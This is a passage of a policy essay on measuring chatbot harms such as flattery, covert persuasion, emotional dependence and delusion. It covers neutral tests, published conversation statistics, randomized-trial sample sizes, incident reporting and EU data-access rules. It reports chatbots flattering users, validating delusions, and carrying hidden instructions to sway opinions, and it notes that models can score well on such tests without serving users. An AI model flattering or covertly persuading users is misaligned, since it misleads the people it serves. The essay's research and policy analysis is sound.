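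Developers already decide how their models discuss contested subjects, and users cannot vote those developers out, so a lack of regulation is not neutral. This is a good reason to make the decisions public, but it does little to justify having a government ministry make them.

### Measuring without judging opinions

A regulator can require tests that officials can score without deciding which opinion is right. To test for flattery, researchers could write 100 family quarrels and describe each one to the model twice with the same facts, changing only who is asking. If the model answers that the asker was right and the other person was wrong in 80 quarrels when the first person asks, and in 75 when the second asks, it must have contradicted itself in at least 55 quarrels, because 80 + 75 − 100 = 55.

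Some tests for deception are also neutral. UK AISI has published RealityTest, which measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked, in five languages and in both text and speech.

To address covert persuasion, a rule could require companies to record any hidden instruction to promote a product, candidate or policy, and to disclose it to users or an inspector. The rule would apply whichever side the instruction favoured. It would have covered the chatbot with the secret instruction about basic income, whether or not anyone changed their mind.

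A rule about flattery could likewise require developers to run a fixed test on every version before release and publish the score, without setting a pass mark. In April 2025, such a test would have cost OpenAI little and given the uneasy testers a score to weigh against the favourable A/B results.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to harm. Rules that require testing and disclosure would suit this situation because they produce evidence and commit the government to little else. If the test scores turn out not to predict anything that matters to users, the regulator can replace the test.

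Developers could still do well on these tests without serving users better. A model that never takes sides would not contradict itself in any of the 100 quarrels, but it would be useless to someone who needed honest advice. A model with a steady political slant would also pass, because it would give both sides the same biased answer. A company could also publish an excellent score for the model alone, then add a memory feature that makes it more agreeable with users it has a lot of information about.

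No test of this kind can detect loss of skill, because the loss builds up over months or years of use. A developer can check before release whether an AI tutor gives away answers, but cannot know then what its users will have forgotten a year later.

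## Measuring effects on users after release

To learn what people have forgotten after a year of using its model, a developer has to wait a year and then compare them with similar people who didn't use it. Studying one person isn't enough, because a person's skills, opinions and friendships change for many reasons. In two large random groups, those other reasons roughly balance out, so the comparison can reveal a difference too small for anyone to feel. So far, developers have mostly published simpler statistics on how often worrying conversations occur.

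### What the developers have counted

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company defined several kinds of worrying conversation, had clinicians review the definitions, and estimated how many users and messages met them. The last column below assumes 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience at the time.

| Possible sign of | Users in a given week | Messages | People per week |
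|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change the numbers a lot, because a system that catches most rare cases will also flag many false ones. Suppose 100 users in 100,000 are planning suicide, and a detector catches 80 of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. It flags about 100 people by mistake, so the company counts about 180 cases instead of 100, and more than half of those are false.

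The estimates have no comparison group, so even a perfect count would not show how ChatGPT affected these people. Many were surely ill or lonely before they started using it, and it may have helped some of them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for less dramatic harm in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They asked how often a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or hand decisions over to the model. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as coding help. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each risk, and grouped similar cases into summaries so that no researcher had to read users' messages.

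According to Anthropic, the risk to users' beliefs was severe in about one conversation in 1,300, the risk to their moral judgements in one in 2,100, and the risk to their decisions in one in 6,000. Mild cases were far more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 for each risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind. The risk to beliefs most often came from the model agreeing with what users already thought.

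The researchers compared the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe".

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had acted on what Claude told them. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and taking actions that seemed to go against their own values in 0.018%. They treat both figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot. Privacy rules limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over several months. They did not count the loss of a skill as harm unless people needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Even if the husband in the Christmas quarrel had used Claude and his conversation had been sampled, the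 study would not have captured his sister-in-law's wait for an apology.

Users' ratings of conversations cannot replace tracking how users fare afterwards. Users gave risky conversations more thumbs-up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, but those who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversation favourably.

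Newer figures are more limited. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours straight. A more relevant measurement comes from a document that an OpenAI employee leaked to the New York Times. Faisal (2026) summarises the newspaper's report in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. Users wanted advice about their own lives in roughly 15% of conversations, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other dealings with people. OpenAI's researchers had warned that the advice could inflame users' emotions and give definite answers to questions like "Will he love me again?" The company told the newspaper it was working on a test of how new versions answer difficult questions about relationships.

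*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends separately measuring what a system does, how people use it, and how they fare. A four-week trial from joint work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, described in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), illustrates why. The researchers assigned people to different ways of talking to a chatbot and different kinds of conversation, and in the updated report neither made a significant difference to how people fared. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have been struggling already.

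### How many people a comparison takes

Suppose a developer gives a new version to n people, leaves another n on the old one, and measures an outcome in standard deviations. Chance alone will make the two averages differ, typically by about √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect d at the usual 5% level, d must be 2.8 times that figure. (A result has to reach 1.96 times to pass the 5% test, and the other 0.84 makes it pass four times in five.) Solving

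d = 2.8 × √(2/n)

for n gives 15.7/d², the same formula as for a persuasion test before release. The 0.034 SD effect of covert remarks about basic income therefore takes about 13,600 people in each group.

Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then compare each person's final answer with the one their earlier answers predicted. If the earlier answers account for a share R² of the variation in final answers, the number needed is multiplied by 1 − R². Velez and colleagues had six earlier measurements of each participant's attitude. Their margin of error suggests that these measurements, with some other background data, accounted for about 79% of the variation, which would cut the number needed from 13,600 to about 2,800.

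| Effect | People per group | With similar earlier measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 SD, one overt conversation | 121 | 25 |
| 0.17 SD, covert praise of social media | 543 | 112 |
| 0.034 SD, covert remarks over eight weeks | 13,600 | 2,800 |
| 0.01 SD, an invented smaller effect | 157,000 | 32,000 |

These numbers are small for a developer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. Two groups of 13,600 are 0.003% of them. Even if only one in 100 people answered a survey, OpenAI could fill both groups by inviting 0.3% of its users.

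Measuring these effects is much harder for an outside group. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters and got 2,566 usable final answers. At that rate, recruiting two groups of 2,800 would take almost 11 million invitations. Outsiders also can't change ChatGPT's instructions for half of its users, so the team needed its own chatbot. A study the size of theirs had only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD by the 5% test above.

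A single plaintiff has a sample of one and no control group. In the same data, a person's final answer typically differed from the predicted one by about 0.45 SD, 13 times the effect, so ordinary changes of mind would hide the effect in any one plaintiff.

### Control groups when a model changes

OpenAI's A/B tests already compare old and new versions on small groups of users. A test that could detect harm would need a few more steps:

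1. Before an update, the company invites a random sample of users into a study and surveys those who agree.
2. It randomly gives half of them the new version and keeps the other half on the old one.
3. After eight weeks, and again after six months, it asks both groups the same questions about their opinions, friendships and quarrels, and sets them a short task to do without AI.
4. It compares people by the version they were assigned, including those who hardly used it.
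5. It publishes the result, whatever it is.

Anthropic has called for randomized trials and interviews with users to follow up its count of risky conversations. A company could run a trial without delaying the release for users outside it, but the trial may also produce evidence for plaintiffs.

A company can handle consent by asking users for it before randomly splitting them into two groups. Facebook instead relied on its terms of use when it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people for a week to see whether their moods changed, and it caused an outcry when it reported the experiment in 2014. People who volunteer may differ from other users, but the two groups still resemble each other, so the comparison between them is fair.

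An outside body could run the survey, which would address both privacy and the developer's control of the data. The developer would give it only a code number and a version for each participant. The outside body would not see participants' conversations, and the developer would not see their answers about their marriages. The developer would still choose which updates to study unless the law specified them.

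Such a test compares one version with another, so it would show no difference if both flattered people equally. It could also miss a slow drift. Suppose ten updates in a row each make users 0.01 SD less satisfied with their friends. Detecting any one of these changes takes 157,000 people per group. But if the company keeps one control group on the original version throughout, the gap reaches 0.1 SD by the end, and 1,570 people per group are enough to detect it. The company would have to keep the old model running for a year or more, changing it only for urgent safety fixes.

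The sister-in-law would not appear in the survey unless she used the same chatbot. To reach people like her, researchers would have to ask participants to pass a questionnaire to a relative or friend, and many would refuse.

### Reports of harm, as for medicines

Regulators approve most medicines after trials on a few thousand people, so rare side effects often appear only once millions are taking them. In the United States, a drug's maker must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report directly. Nobody knows how many reactions go unreported, so analysts compare the reports about different drugs. If 6% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, against 2% of the reports about all others, that is a reason to investigate but not proof that the drug causes it.

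Chatbots have something similar on a very small scale. The Human Line Project, a support group, collects accounts of mental harm through a form on its website. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians read 185 of these accounts, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. They judged that 102 described delusions and that the chatbot had validated the beliefs in 50 of those. Four accounts described a death by suicide. People chose to submit these accounts and nobody verified them, so the paper presents the results as an early signal, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it.

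Most reports that gave a date put the start of the harm between April and September 2025. GPT-4o's flattering update came out that April, as did a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier conversations, but the number of users was also growing. The form for relatives had a question about which chatbot the person used, but none about which version. A form inside the chatbot could record the version automatically, letting analysts compare versions as they compare drugs.

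Relatives and others also reported a loss of insight more often than the people affected did, by 38 percentage points. A scheme that took reports only from users would therefore miss many people who did not realise they were ill.

A scheme like this suits harms that somebody notices. The relatives' form lists harms such as hospital admission, arrest, divorce and the loss of a job. Nobody would use it to report that they had become slightly worse at judging an argument, or that someone had never apologized. Reporting is free and requires no proof, but it misses much the same harms as lawsuits do.

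Privacy is a smaller problem here than elsewhere because people choose what to send, though a relative can describe someone who has not agreed. Developers can't suppress reports that go to an independent body, but they control the figures needed to judge how common the reported harms are. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) combines OpenAI's published rates with the number of chatbot users to estimate how many people chatbots harm, which requires treating ChatGPT as typical of all chatbots. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% during 2024 and 2025, so any error in that assumption now affects the estimate more.

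Governments are starting to require reports, mostly on severe events. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents such as deaths, and reports under California's SB 53 concern catastrophes. From July 2027, California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in that number could mean that more users were in danger or that the chatbot had become better at noticing them.

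Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order a manufacturer to run a new study of a drug already on sale when reports suggest a serious risk. Chatbot regulation mostly lacks a similar step.

### Access for outside researchers

On 31 August 2026 the EU brought ChatGPT under the strictest rules of its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law written mainly for social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes it as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. By January 2027 OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing risks, including those to minors, elections and users' physical and mental well-being.

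It is unclear whether this covers ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, but that much of its use involves no web search. The designation does not seem to separate search from other uses. They argue that chat could count as a "related system", which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. If that argument fails, OpenAI might have to study how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it answers someone who has quarrelled with a relative.

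Under the law, researchers can use whatever data is publicly accessible on the service, or apply for internal data to study one of the risks the law names. Public data is valuable on a social network but not on a chatbot, where nearly all conversations are private. According to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, applicants for internal data must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Coimisiún na Meán would probably handle requests to OpenAI, whose European company is in Ireland.

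Researchers must also say which data they want and why the request is necessary and proportionate. Tech Policy Press notes that the data can be hard to define. For example, someone outside OpenAI may not know whether the company scores conversations for flattery or keeps the scores. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that serious legal, technical and organisational barriers remain. Nevertheless, Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using the system to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

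A well-designed request could avoid most of the privacy problem. Researchers could ask OpenAI to calculate the weekly rate of undeserved agreement in each version of ChatGPT, using an outside group's grading rules, and would never have to read a conversation. Individual users would not have to consent to the release of an average. The researchers would still have to trust OpenAI's calculation unless an auditor could repeat it.

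Access also gives researchers only the data a company already has. OpenAI would not have to survey its users or keep a control group, so researchers could learn that flattery had risen by a third without learning whether anyone was worse off.

### Conversations that users donate

Users can give researchers their conversations without the developer's help. ChatGPT lets people download their history, and European law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. A university could recruit a panel of users and collect their conversations every month, along with a survey. Before sending the conversations, users would run software on their own computers to remove names, and could delete anything they prefer to keep private. The survey would let researchers connect what the model said to how the person was doing, which they can rarely do with company logs.

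WildChat (2024) collected a million conversations with users' consent by offering free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record and publish what they typed. But people who know that strangers will read their words may avoid the subjects that matter most here, and WildChat did not track what happened in its users' lives.

Consent is clearest in this approach, but only the donor gives it. The husband can donate his account of the quarrel, but his sister-in-law, whose miscarriage it describes, has not agreed. Removing her name does little to protect her if a reader knows the family. Researchers could reduce the risk by running the grading software on the donor's computer and collecting only the scores.

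Researchers could detect a change in what a chatbot says with a panel of a few hundred people, since each person donates many replies. They would still need thousands of people to detect a small change in how users live. A panel also has no randomly assigned control group. When one company updates its model and a rival does not, researchers can compare how the two groups of users change over the following months, which rules out shared causes such as the season or the news. But people who chose different chatbots may have changed in different ways even without the update.

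### What to measure, and who could act on it

All four approaches require someone to choose which outcomes to measure, and there is no agreed list. A survey can measure a shift in opinion only if it includes questions on the right subject, but testing many outcomes creates false alarms. If an update has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect. A stricter threshold solves this but requires a larger sample. Detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 25,800 people per group instead of 13,600.

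If a company chooses the outcomes after seeing the data, it can easily publish only the ones that look good. An outside body should therefore choose the outcomes and set the date of the last survey in advance. Even careful academics sometimes drop follow-ups. Velez and colleagues, for example, cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the last one they ran, because the effect was so small.

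If people who received an update end up further left or right than people who did not, the update shifted their politics. A regulator can then ask the company why, without judging whether left or right is better.

The regulator also needs the power to make the company act on the results. From January 2027 the European Commission will be able to use the DSA, which requires a company to reduce the risks its service creates, even if no injured user has been identified. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The EU's AI Office has separate powers over the underlying models.

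American regulators can demand information more easily than they can order changes. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. It can demand such reports without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But to stop a practice on the grounds that it is unfair, the FTC must show substantial injury, as Florida must in its suit against OpenAI.

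A population study could help meet that test. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, and Florida's courts give weight to the FTC's interpretations. Proof that a shopping assistant cost 100 million people $5 each would probably be enough. But under the same policy, emotional and other subjective harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so proof that an update had left 100 million people slightly less satisfied with their friends might not be enough.
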